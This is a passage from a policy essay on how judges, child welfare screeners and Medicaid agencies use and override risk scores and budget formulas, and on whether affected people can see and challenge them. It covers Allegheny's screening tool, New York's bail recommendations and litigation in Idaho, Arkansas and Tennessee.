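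These comparisons count an override as a mistake if it leads to more misconduct. That standard is defensible for bail where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, as in the city Angelova and colleagues studied. Sentencing has other aims. In Virginia, judges were more lenient with young defendants than the tool recommended, even though young people reoffend more, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool still raised young defendants' probability of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and full compliance would have raised it by 15. In the journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Someone who thinks young defendants are less to blame than older ones will see many of these overrides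 as corrections.

Even in bail cases, whether a tool appears to improve decisions can depend on one's values. Imai and colleagues found that the more harm one attributes to cash bail, the better Utah's decisions with the PSA look compared with those made without it.

Green's distrust of human oversight seems justified for most judges on the narrower question of prediction. Being able to override a score did not make their decisions more accurate in the mid-Atlantic city. Dane County is the main exception, and its commissioners improved on the tool mostly by not requiring cash bail.

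### Departures that anyone can count

A recorded recommendation makes overrides far easier to audit, whether or not they improve accuracy. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, October 2025) analyzed 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. New York's tool, which is separate from the PSA, scores how likely a person is to return to court. It recommended release without conditions for 88 percent of people.

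Judges followed that recommendation in 83 percent of misdemeanor cases, 51 percent of nonviolent felony cases and 30 percent of violent felony cases. For violent felonies involving guns, the figure was 11 percent. When the tool advised against unconditional release in a felony case, judges almost always agreed.

The low figure for violent felonies is odd given the purpose of bail in New York. Judges are supposed to set bail to secure a person's return to court, and may not set it because they think the person is dangerous. People charged with violent felonies are more likely than others to come back. Among those the tool recommended for release who got out before trial, 92 percent attended every court date. Judges may have detained the people less likely to return, so the rate for everyone the tool recommended could be lower, but it would have to be much lower to justify so many departures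 from the recommendations. More likely, judges were weighing danger anyway. The law leaves room for this because the statute also requires them to consider any history of using or possessing firearms and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm.

The tool recommended release at almost the same rate for every racial group charged with violent felonies. The judges' decisions then diverged:

| Violent felony, release recommended | Judge released without conditions | Judge set bail |
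|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 26% | 44% |
| Hispanic defendants | 32% | 39% |
| White defendants | 43% | 29% |

Controlling for other factors narrowed the gap between Black and white defendants from 17 to 9 percentage points for release and from 15 to 6 for bail. Much of the original gap arose because judges held criminal history and unstable housing against defendants. The tool had already counted both factors, so in effect they were counted twice.

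Release also depended on where a defendant was arrested. Among people charged with nonviolent felonies and recommended for release, judges released 72 percent in the Bronx and about 40 percent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

Without a tool, auditors making comparisons like these would need another way to show that the defendants posed similar risks. The tool's recommendation provides a common measure, and the city had a recommendation on file for each case. Kentucky's records allowed a similar check. Albright found that Black defendants there gained less from the new recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Megan Stevenson, who studied the reform first, had also found that uneven responses across the state could widen racial gaps. A tool that recommends the same treatment for people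 with the same score can therefore increase inequality between them when judges choose whether to follow it.

Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges had looked at the recommendation, so some of what they counted as overrides may be ordinary disagreement rather than deliberate override. Their data also grouped robbery with homicide, sex offenses and kidnapping, which could hide differences that any judge would consider. A remaining gap of 9 points is a good reason to investigate but does not prove that judges were biased.

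### Appealing an override

A defendant can't rely on totals, as an auditor can, because he has to show that his own judge was wrong. Suppose Reyes's lawyer proves that the missed court date was recorded in error, and the tool now recommends release. If the judge sets bail anyway and gives no reason, the lawyer has no reasoning to challenge. She can tell a reviewing court that the tool recommended release, which is more than she could have said without a tool and might persuade the court to look again. But the recommendation is advisory, and the court can suppose that the judge relied on something else in the file.

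New York's figures would not help a defendant much more. A Black defendant could use them to show that judges follow the tool less often for Black defendants, but that would not be enough under *McCleskey*.

Utah's defendants had even less information when the judge made the first decision. Judges worked from a file that contained the charges, a police officer's account of the arrest, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in half of cases, the PSA. They decided without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer could dispute anything in the file. Imai and colleagues point out that the defendant could not know what the judge had considered. A later hearing could reverse the decision, but the defendant might be in jail until then.

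Requiring judges to give reasons could close some of this gap, depending on what counts as a reason. Kentucky required a reason each time a judge overrode its 2011 recommendation. Judges decided bail by phone, with the defendant absent, and could meet the requirement by saying a few words, such as "flight risk," to a court employee. That phrase only restates the conclusion, so it gives the defendant no more to dispute than if the judge had given no reason.

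Virginia required judges to give written reasons only for sentences outside its guidelines. The state added diversion to the sentences the guidelines allowed and kept the ordinary prison or jail term as an option, so a judge could refuse to divert a low-risk offender without explaining why in writing. Judges complied with the guidelines about 80 percent of the time, but with diversion recommendations less than half the time. The requirement for written reasons may not explain this gap, because the guidelines let judges choose within a range, while diversion meant giving up prison or jail altogether. Neither state's experience isolates the effect of a duty to explain, and neither study counted appeals.

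A useful reason would name a fact that the defendant can dispute. If a judge wrote that she had refused release because the defendant had an out-of-state address, the defense lawyer could show that the defendant had moved back, or cite the finding that such addresses predict little. Auditors could also see which reasons tend to accompany bad overrides, instead of having to infer them as they do now.

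The Fifth Circuit declined to require Harris County to give written reasons in every case. A rule that required reasons only for overrides would be less demanding. According to New York's figures, judges departed from a release recommendation in roughly a quarter of the cases they decided, or about 20,000 a year. Writing a sentence or two for each would be a real burden on a busy court, though much less of one than writing an opinion in every case.

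## Child welfare: who can correct or challenge a screening score

Like bail judges, child welfare workers often overrule their tools, and there is somewhat better evidence that the workers' judgment improves decisions. But parents know even less about their scores than defendants do. Eric Loomis had a copy of his COMPAS report, while parents in Pittsburgh cannot find out their family's score.

The Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The tool helps staff decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate.

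### From a phone call to a score

Under Pennsylvania law, the county must investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse, so the tool plays no part in those decisions. Staff have a choice about reports of neglect, truancy or drug use by parents. In 2017 these made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports the county received, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). A 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes how staff handle them:

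1. Someone calls the hotline. A call screener writes down the allegation and identifies the children and adults involved.
2. The software looks up those people in a county database that links earlier child welfare reports with other records, such as jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care.
3. A statistical model estimates how likely it is that a judge will order each child's removal from home within two years, and converts the estimate to a score from 1 to 20. The highest score in the household counts, so if one child scores 12 and another 16, the family gets a 16.
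4. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software defaults to an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, it displays "low-risk protocol" and defaults to no investigation.
5. A supervisor makes the decision and can override either default.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. But the model predicts whether officials will remove the child. If they remove children too readily from a certain kind of family, the model will learn to rate such families as risky. Sarah Morris, a Denver lawyer interviewed for the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, calls this a feedback loop.

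The county responds that removal decisions are reasonably independent of the agency because a judge makes them after hearing lawyers for all sides. It also checked the first version's scores against hospital records. Children who scored 20, the top score, were about 21 times as likely as those who scored 1 to need hospital care for a self-inflicted injury (0.65 percent against 0.03 percent). The score therefore tracks some real harm, although more than 99 percent of the children who scored 20 had no such injury.

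### Staff who overruled the tool

The county called the highest scores in the tool's first version "mandatory", but supervisors could still refuse to investigate. Between August 2016 and November 2018, they investigated 61 percent of the families with mandatory scores and 31 percent of those with low ones.

In the first year, a technical fault caused the system to display wrong scores for some reports, which made it possible to test how much staff relied on the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) later compared the screeners' decisions with both the displayed and the correct scores. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the decisions matched the correct scores more closely. In contrast, judges who received miscalculated sentencing guidelines had shifted their decisions toward the errors.

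The screeners had an advantage over those judges because they could look up many of the records behind the score and knew what the caller had alleged. But if a screener had read the records and never looked at the score, their decisions would also have tracked the correct score. So the study is good evidence that wrong scores did not badly mislead the staff, but weaker evidence that anyone noticed the scores were wrong.

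In a survey for Allegheny County, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they saw one frequently. Screeners cannot change a score, but they can report it through the software. Kawakami and colleagues (2022) found that some screeners felt the agency discounted their feedback. Staff didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighted each item, so some reran it with slightly different data to see how the score changed. Daniel Reyes's lawyer used the same method on his bail score, but in Allegheny only staff can do this.

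### Did the tool widen racial gaps or narrow them?

Ho and Burke's Associated Press report, *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (2022), describes a study by a Carnegie Mellon University team. The team found that in the tool's first years, it flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation, and workers disagreed with its scores about a third of the time. Another study estimated that the tool on its own would have sent investigators to two-thirds of Black children, compared with about half of all other children. County officials called the Carnegie Mellon research "hypothetical".

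Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023) instead compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using reports the tool did not affect to account for other changes over time. They estimated that among the highest-risk reports, the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Among investigated children, the gap in removal rates fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points.

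Both findings can be right because they use different comparisons. Suppose workers deciding alone would investigate 50 percent of Black children and 40 percent of white children. The tool alone would select 62 and 45 percent, and workers who can see its scores would investigate 46 and 42 percent. The gap is widest for the tool alone, at 17 points, but giving workers the tool narrows the gap in actual investigations from 10 points to 4. This could happen if workers accept low scores for Black families they would otherwise have investigated, and reject high scores that the allegation does not support.

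A second evaluation, by Stanford researchers, provides weaker evidence in the same direction. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) reports that the racial gap shrank by 32 percent for investigations and disappeared for removals, but neither change was statistically significant. The gap for opening cases fell by 92 percent, a statistically significant change.

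The Stanford evaluation also shows why comparisons over time need a control group. After the tool was introduced, the share of neglect investigations that led the county to open a case fell by 20 percent. The share for abuse reports, which the tool does not screen, fell by 18.4 percent, so the tool may not have caused most of the drop in neglect cases. The period after its introduction also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic.

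### Two randomized trials

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, from November 2020 to March 2022. Their trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The workers who decided whether to investigate could consult a score only for randomly chosen households.

Larimer's workers decide in teams of about six. A team reads the call aloud, checks the family's history and discusses the report until everyone agrees. When the score was available, teams consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions.

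Children whose teams had the score were later 6 percentage points, or 29 percent, less likely to need hospital treatment for injuries, which implies a fall from roughly 21 children in 100 to 15. The county made better choices about which families to investigate, without investigating more families overall.

The hospital result comes from the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year. Grimon and Mills chose this smaller group after registering the trial, to allow time for injuries to appear and because workers could see every family's score once the trial ended. They report that the main result also holds for all 4,681 children, which makes the late choice less worrying. The trial was part of a research program led by the tool's developers, but the measure of injuries came from hospitals.

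Workers who saw the score did not investigate more high-scoring children than workers who didn't. The score was based on the family's history and left out the new allegation, and the teams' notes suggest that this let workers think harder about the call. They paid more attention to who had custody and to every child in the home. Their training had included cases where the score would be misleading. The score can be low for a child with no history even when a caller describes sexual abuse, or high for a child with a long history when the caller describes nothing that legally counts as neglect.

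Grimon and Mills also found that access to the score halved racial gaps in injuries. Black children made up less than 4 percent of the sample, or about 170 children, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes the second trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors used the score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial gaps.

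In Northampton, though, the score also led officials to place more of the highest-risk children in foster care. If those placements protected children from abuse, the score worked as intended. The fall in later reports may be partly because children in foster care were no longer at home for anyone to report on. Either way, a high score made a parent more likely to lose her child, which gives her a strong reason to check it.

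### Why judgment helped more than in bail

Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made worse predictions than the tool they overrode. Child welfare workers probably differed partly because they had fresh, relevant information from the call, which Larimer's tool left out by design. The few skilled bail judges also seemed to use facts that their tool lacked.

Working conditions also differ between child welfare screening and bail hearings. Allegheny screeners typically spend 30 to 60 minutes on a report before a supervisor decides, and Larimer's teams must decide unanimously. A bail hearing may last a minute or two.

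Part of the contrast comes from which outcomes the researchers measured. Angelova and colleagues judged bail decisions by missed court dates and new arrests, the kind of outcome a bail tool is built to predict. Grimon and Mills judged investigations by children's injuries, but the tool they studied was trained to predict removals from the home. A worker who cares about injuries has more room to improve on a tool that predicts something else.

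The trials also give stronger evidence that the tool helped workers than that workers improved on what the tool would have done alone, because no group of families in Larimer had a computer decide without people. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the best the tool could have done alone, and found that workers with the score did at least as well in preventing harm. They describe that estimate as imprecise.

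Neither trial tested whether parents could challenge anything. Larimer families whom the county decided not to investigate often never learned that someone had reported them. A trial or an audit can correctly show that a tool works overall even if its score led an investigator to one mother because of somebody else's jail record.

### What a parent could catch

In an invented case, a neighbor reports that Tanya Brooks often leaves her 9-year-old son alone. The county's software mistakenly links her to the jail booking of a cousin with the same name, so her family scores 18 instead of 15. The screener sees "high-risk protocol". The booking looks genuine and nothing in the call contradicts it, so the supervisor accepts the default and sends an investigator.

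Brooks would have spotted the mistake in seconds because she knows she has never been to jail. Correcting the record would not undo the investigation, but it could prevent another, because Allegheny calculates a new score with each report from whatever the database contains at the time. In the Larimer trial, 42 percent of children were the subject of another report before the trial ended. State rules remove unfounded reports after about a year and four months, but a false link to a jail booking has no such time limit.

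Allegheny has published a good deal that would help an expert. For example, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* methodology report (2019) lists the weighted variables in the tool's second version. Unlike Loomis, who could check his answers but not the weights, a parent in Pittsburgh could look up the weights in that version but not the facts the tool had used about her. She would need both to rerun her score.

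### The case for keeping scores private

In 2019 only call screeners and their supervisors could see a score, not investigators or the courts. The county said it controlled access to limit stigma, and the Associated Press (2017) had reported that the county kept scores from investigators to avoid biasing them. Ho and Burke (2022) found that parents and their lawyers were not allowed to know the scores either.

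These are good reasons to keep a score from an investigator, who ought to look at the home with an open mind, but they don't explain why a parent should not see it. The score won't bias a parent against herself, and because it is based on past records, she can't game it any more than a defendant can.

A better defense is that the score's role ends once the investigation starts. To remove a child, the county has to persuade a judge with evidence about the home, and the parents' lawyer can contest that evidence, so on this view there is no score to rebut. But an investigation is a serious intrusion even if it finds nothing, and it can uncover problems that lead to removal. Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, told the AP that she could not prove what effect the tool had on her clients' cases.

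Privacy also complicates full disclosure. The score draws on records about everyone in the household, so a complete list of inputs could reveal a partner's psychiatric treatment to a mother. The county could avoid much of this problem by showing each adult only their own records. Those would be enough for Brooks to find the false booking.

### Larimer's plan and Oregon's retreat

While Larimer County was testing its tool, Thad Paul, a manager there, told the AP that keeping scores from families would be "unethical", and the county planned to share them if it adopted the tool. It did adopt the tool, but it is unclear whether it shared the scores. In late 2023, Anjana Samant of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told the ABA Journal that the ACLU knew of no agency that gave the score to investigated parents or their lawyers.

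Even if Larimer did share the scores, parents might not have been able to do much with them, because the county could not have explained how a score was reached. In Ho and Burke's *Not magic*, a county spokeswoman said that the outside developers held the variables and weights and that the county did not have "this level of detail".

Oregon introduced a statewide screening tool in 2018, modeled on Allegheny's, and did not share its scores. The tool took account of a child's race and then applied a correction meant to reduce bias. Oregon dropped it over equity concerns in June 2022, two months after the AP's first investigation, which centered on Allegheny's tool. This ended the tool's scoring for every family, but did not by itself reopen investigations that earlier scores had prompted.

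### Disability and the Hackneys

The ACLU audited Allegheny's tool with the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* says the tool could lead the county to investigate a larger share of reports about Black families than of reports about other families. It also raises concerns about households that include people with disabilities. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both organizations, also lists their finding that the tool has no mechanism for amending past data.

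According to Ho and Burke, the audit found that a history of using county mental health and other behavioral health services could raise a child's score by up to three points. Under the thresholds the county described in 2024, three points would move a family from 15, where the software has no default, to 18, where it defaults to an investigation.

The tool has also tracked whether family members received Supplemental Security Income, a federal disability benefit. The county defends this partly by saying that disabled children are more likely to be abused or neglected. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, says every child welfare risk assessment she knows of considers parents' mental health and substance use. Traci LaLiberte, who studies disability and child welfare, answers that disabled parents are overrepresented in the system but that no evidence shows they harm their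 children at higher rates.

Both sides could be right about the facts they cite. If agencies have been too quick to remove children from disabled parents, disability will predict removal accurately even where it does not predict harm. A disabled parent would then have no error to correct, like a Louisiana prisoner whom TIGER rates on an accurate file. She would have to challenge the choice to predict removal or the use of disability data.

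Several people filed civil rights complaints in fall 2022, and the Associated Press (2023) reported the following January that the U.S. Justice Department was scrutinizing the tool. Frank, who represented one of the families, said the department opened a formal investigation in February 2023. The department does not appear to have published any findings. On its blog, NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the tool, doubts that the inquiry is still active.

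Frank's clients were Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who have intellectual disabilities. In October 2021 they took their 7-month-old daughter to the hospital because she was refusing her bottle, and doctors found that she was dehydrated and malnourished. The county took custody of her the next month. Frank says that when the couple asked how to get her back, their caseworker replied, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If that is accurate, the caseworker either was guessing or had learned something that the county says caseworkers never see. The Hackneys could not find out which because officials would not disclose any score.

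The couple sued the county and several of its staff in February 2024. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) describes the claims, which include disability discrimination and due process violations. The suit alleges that a caseworker recorded two or three feedings a day when family members took turns feeding the baby six to nine times. It also accuses the county of giving misleading testimony and suppressing evidence that favored the parents. News reports on the complaint do not mention the tool.

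By April 2026, a federal judge had refused to dismiss the case, according to NCCPR. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that the county discriminated. NCCPR argues that the algorithm will in effect be on trial too, but the defendants are the county and its staff, and NCCPR doesn't report any comment by the judge on the algorithm. There appears to have been no later ruling by early December 2026.

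WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter* reported that the foster parents had adopted the Hackneys' daughter in the meantime, although Ward wrote in March 2024 that a hearing on permanent custody was still two months away.

Access to the score might not have changed this outcome. A hospital's concern about a malnourished baby would probably have led to an investigation even without the tool, and if the feeding record was wrong, a person made the error. The Hackneys knew what the caseworker had written and could dispute it in court, but they could not tell whether the score had affected the case.

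### Open to researchers, closed to parents

Allegheny has allowed far more scrutiny than most agencies that use such tools. It commissioned an ethical review and evaluations of the tool's use and effects, published them, and gave data to outside researchers, including some who became critics. The county chose and paid for the evaluators, which is a reason for a little caution about their findings, but Rittenhouse and colleagues reached broadly similar conclusions about race. The county's openness comes close to what Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require, and it has probably made the tool better. After the first evaluations, for example, the county stopped predicting whether someone would report a family again, since a new report doesn't necessarily mean serious abuse or neglect.

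That openness does not extend to parents, who have the most reason to look for a mistake. A parent cannot complete the first step of a challenge because the county does not tell her that a score contributed to the decision to investigate. Research cannot make up for this, because evaluators work with records from which the county has removed people's names. They could not call Brooks to ask about the jail booking, and they could measure how often errors like the one in her case occur only if they had some way to recognize them.

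Sending investigated parents their scores and the records about them would take staff time, as would handling the disputes that followed. But the county has paid for scrutiny before. About a third of the roughly $1.19 million it spent on the first version of the tool went to evaluating it.

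## Medicaid formulas: notices, reasons and appeals

Parents in Pittsburgh cannot see their scores, but people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans who are poor or disabled, have a clear right to challenge a cut in their care. Federal Medicaid rules adopt the hearing standards of *Goldberg v. Kelly*, so a state must give its reasons and offer a hearing. Idaho, Arkansas and Tennessee had these duties but still left many people without a workable way to correct a formula's mistake. The lawsuits that followed produced some of the best evidence that a written formula is easier to challenge than an official's judgment once outsiders can examine the formula.

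### How Idaho's formula set a budget

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities who could otherwise live in an institution. Each year an assessor visits the person, talks to a guardian or relative, and fills in a six-page form about needs such as feeding, dressing and mobility. The assessor then types the answers into the state's budget software.

The software starts with a fixed sum, called the constant, and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. The ruling in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) gives the first steps for one plaintiff, K.C.:

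| | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | $24,476.75 |
| Age | −$3,190.68 | $21,286.07 |
| Living situation | +$8,881.87 | $30,167.94 |

The software then raised or lowered the total based on other answers to set her budget for the year. For toileting, for example, the assessor chose one of four levels, from "independent" to "total support", and a higher level increased the budget. K.C. then had to plan services that cost no more than that budget.

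To build the tool, the state started with 3,512 participants' records from 2009 and 2010. Staff threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems, and others were incomplete or implausible, including one with a budget of $24 million. Staff loaded 998 records into the statistical software, which could use only 733. The state did not find out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that the other 265 lacked essential assessment data.

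Of the 3,512 records in the original sample, 79 percent went unused. The judge, B. Lynn Winmill, wrote that 66 percent of the original sample did, but that figure fits only the roughly 2,200 records left after the first discard.

The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result. The number may have been sufficient, but it matters more whether the surviving records resembled the missing ones. The state's own analyst found that one region was substantially underrepresented, apparently because it had changed its record-keeping. Winmill also thought that, with so many known errors, there were probably others nobody had found.

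Program staff estimated that the tool gave too little to 10 to 15 percent of the roughly 3,600 participants, or 360 to 540 people. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but hundreds of people could still have had too little. The state had never checked how many people received inadequate budgets, and it had not recalculated the tool every year, as it knew it should. A program manager testified that the state had meant to test the tool regularly but stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began. The lawsuit therefore delayed an audit that might have settled the dispute.

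### An appeal with little power behind it

The plaintiffs sued in January 2012, after the state cut their budgets. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*, which describes the case from the plaintiffs' side, the state had refused to explain the cuts and called its formulas trade secrets. It later offered to show 12 residents the budget information if they promised to keep it confidential, the Associated Press (2016) reported. They refused. The secret tool was the state's own rather than a vendor's, as with Cnaf in France.

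The state sent participants a notice with copies of the assessment form and the budget calculation, but the notice did not explain why the budget had fallen since the previous year. A participant could see that the software had added $8,881.87 for her living situation and still not know which answer had changed, or why. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, found the notice inadequate because it did not explain the reduction.

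An appeal went first to one of two program managers, who could raise a person's budget only if their "health and safety" required it. The legislature had imposed that standard in 2011, but neither the statute nor any state regulation defined it. One manager said that she used her own judgment and wanted documents such as a physician's report or a psychological evaluation. She did not have to give reasons for a denial.

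The next stage was a hearing, but the hearing officer could only uphold the state's decision or send it back for another look. He could not change the budget or approve a service the state had rejected.

Participants also had trouble proving that an assessor had scored them wrongly. Part of the assessment used a commercial booklet, the Scales of Independent Behavior, which asks how well a person does tasks such as copying a circle or controlling their bowels. Assessors added up the scores by hand and copied them onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let participants look at particular questions and answers but not copy them, and it did not allow the booklet at hearings. The booklet's publisher feared losing sales and worried that people would learn what to answer.

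Most participants would have needed help to appeal. One service coordinator told the court that none of her clients could handle an appeal alone, and that a hearing usually took two to four hours after many more hours of preparation. Of the participants, 859 had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. When a lawyer asked how the state made sure that appeals were filed for people who had no one to file them, the program manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

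The state once had a simpler step, called reconsideration, in which a person reviewed the budget the software had produced. Staff raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered, and the state then abolished the step. The 62 percent is not an error rate for the whole tool, because people with inadequate budgets presumably had the most reason to ask for a review, and some reviewers may have been generous. But it fits the proceduralists' reply to Green that human review works better when it starts with someone's specific complaint.

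### What the judge ordered

The balancing test had favored the agency in *Mathews*, but Winmill used it to require more safeguards in Idaho. The state's own estimate of 10 to 15 percent implied a high risk of error, its system for correcting errors was weak, and better procedures would cost little by comparison. An agency that had tested its formula and found few mistakes would have had a stronger defense.

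He found that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, in violation of due process, and gave the state 90 days to file plans to:

- let participants see the parts of the scoring booklet they needed and use them at a hearing;
- find each participant a competent helper who had committed to the appeal, before confirming any cut;
- define "health and safety" and the evidence that would satisfy it;
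- improve the budget tool and test it regularly.

Winmill also rejected the state's third attempt at a notice. The notice let an assessor tick a box to show that she had "observed or verified" a change in the participant's abilities. If she had relied on someone else's word, the participant might never learn whose. Winmill suggested a separate box for "verified", with a space to explain how, which would give the participant a specific fact to dispute.

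The plaintiffs lost their claim that the program's spending limits were discriminatory on their face. The state could cap budgets as long as it calculated them reliably and let people challenge them.

### The second tool and its manual

The parties settled later in 2016. Idaho agreed to adopt a new budget tool, with 2019 as the goal. In the meantime, participants could keep their budget from the earlier system if it was higher. They also gained the right to copy their scoring booklets, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

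The state chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale for the new tool. In 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for its user's manual. The state was willing to share it, but the publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, was not. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled for the plaintiffs in 2023. She wrote that keeping the manual from participants throughout the process, even during appeals, "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process," according to the ACLU of Idaho's release *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023). The release also reports that 20 states and the District of Columbia use the assessment.

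The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start looking for a tool again. Judges in criminal cases have worried that vendors would withdraw if courts ordered disclosure, as this one did. That is a real drawback of the ruling, though most of the disruption could have been avoided if someone had asked about the manual before choosing the tool. Apparently nobody asked, even though a working group that included the plaintiffs' own lawyers had compared three candidates.

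By then Idaho had also missed a court deadline of June 2022, and each side blames the other. According to committee minutes from the Idaho Legislature (2026), the state was on course to meet the deadline until the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns that spring. Winmill disagreed in the contempt ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025). He found that the state's choice of tool was reasonable. But the federal Medicaid agency had told the state to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time as a condition of pandemic funding, and the state had decided on its own to delay instead of seeking money to run both or asking the court for an extension.

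The judge held the state in contempt but called the question close, and ordered the state only to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He had already appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the parties carry out the settlement. After thirteen years on the case, he wrote that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". The old tool was still in use. In September 2025 Idaho was still holding public sessions on how to choose a replacement, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

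### Arkansas replaces its nurses' judgment

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help a disabled person needed each week, commonly up to 56, according to a case summary by Midpage. In 2016 the state switched to a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. Nurses could no longer adjust the result. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal Medicaid agency had approved the program on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool.

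The plaintiffs in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) alleged that the change cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia. A cut of that size would take someone from 56 hours to about 32.

Litigation also exposed mistakes in the software. *The Verge* reported in 2018 that the vendor had used a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes problems, and that a separate coding error involving cerebral palsy had produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours. A client could not have found either mistake by reading her letter. She might have noticed that her hours made no sense for someone with cerebral palsy, but the formula's operator, unlike a nurse with discretion, could not have acted on that.

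In 2017, the state's highest court upheld a temporary order against the formula. It also held that the plaintiffs did not have to finish the agency's own appeals before suing, so they could challenge the rule without first arguing over their individual hours.

In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula, which by then affected about 8,000 people, the Associated Press (2018) reported. He ruled that the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the rule. The state could meet that duty, which Citron also stressed, without correcting any errors in the formula.

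Within days, legislators approved an emergency rule that let the state keep the formula, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen found the agency in contempt, but the state's highest court reversed him 5 to 2, holding that the emergency rule complied with his order, the newspaper reported.

Arkansas also could not go back to relying on nurses' discretion. A federal Medicaid official told the state that her agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to an email quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. At the start of 2019, Arkansas replaced the formula with a new assessment and written standards that nurses use to determine how much time each task needs. Nurses regained some discretion, and clients still had a written standard they could cite when contesting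 a decision.

### Tennessee's letters and refused hearings

Tennessee's software decides whether people qualify for Medicaid at all. It applies written rules to the facts on file and doesn't predict anything, so its decisions ought to be the easiest kind to check. The consulting firm Deloitte built it, and the state launched it in 2019. Unlike earlier systems, it can approve a renewal overnight without anyone filling in a form, and most people it renews correctly never need to think about it.

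*A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, describes what happened to many of the others. A person can qualify for Medicaid under more than 40 categories, some of which depend on past disability benefits. For years the software did not reliably load the data that identified people in those categories. When the state transferred Michael Hill's file, the software put him in the wrong disability category, calculated that his income was over the limit for it, and began to end his coverage. He should have stayed covered under a category that ignores some of that income.

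The transfer also merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family that had the same case number. The state mailed its requests for information to the wrong address, got no answer, and ended coverage for Davis and her five children. She missed an operation that the state had already approved. The state could not tell whose files it had mixed up, so it relied on the people affected to appeal or reapply, even when their letters were going to the wrong address.

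The software also generated the letters, by adding set phrases to a template. Every letter said that the state had "looked at you for different kinds of coverage". Hill's sister took this to mean that the state had considered the category he belonged in. This was worse than a vague letter because it gave her a false reason to stop looking. More than 179,000 people also got a letter whose only legal citation was to a 95-page set of rules. The state knew that the law required a specific citation, but it kept the general one for over three years after finishing the rules because it thought other changes to the system were more urgent.

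Staff lawyers then screened appeals for a "valid factual dispute" and closed those they thought had none. Samantha Turner appealed when two of her children lost coverage. She told the call center that she, her husband and their other child had qualified, so the two children should as well. The state wrote back to ask what mistake it had made, and closed the appeals when it got no reply in time. Turner was right, but she could not have named the mistake because it was a defect in the state's own software, which failed to extend a certain kind of coverage from parents to their children.

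The court's figures cover all 88,604 timely appeals about ended or renewed coverage between March 2019 and October 2022:

| Outcome | Appeals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State decided for the person without a hearing | 74,629 | 84.2% |
| Case went to a hearing | 6,706 | 7.6% |
| Person withdrew the appeal | 1,502 | 1.7% |
| None of these | 5,767 | 6.5% |

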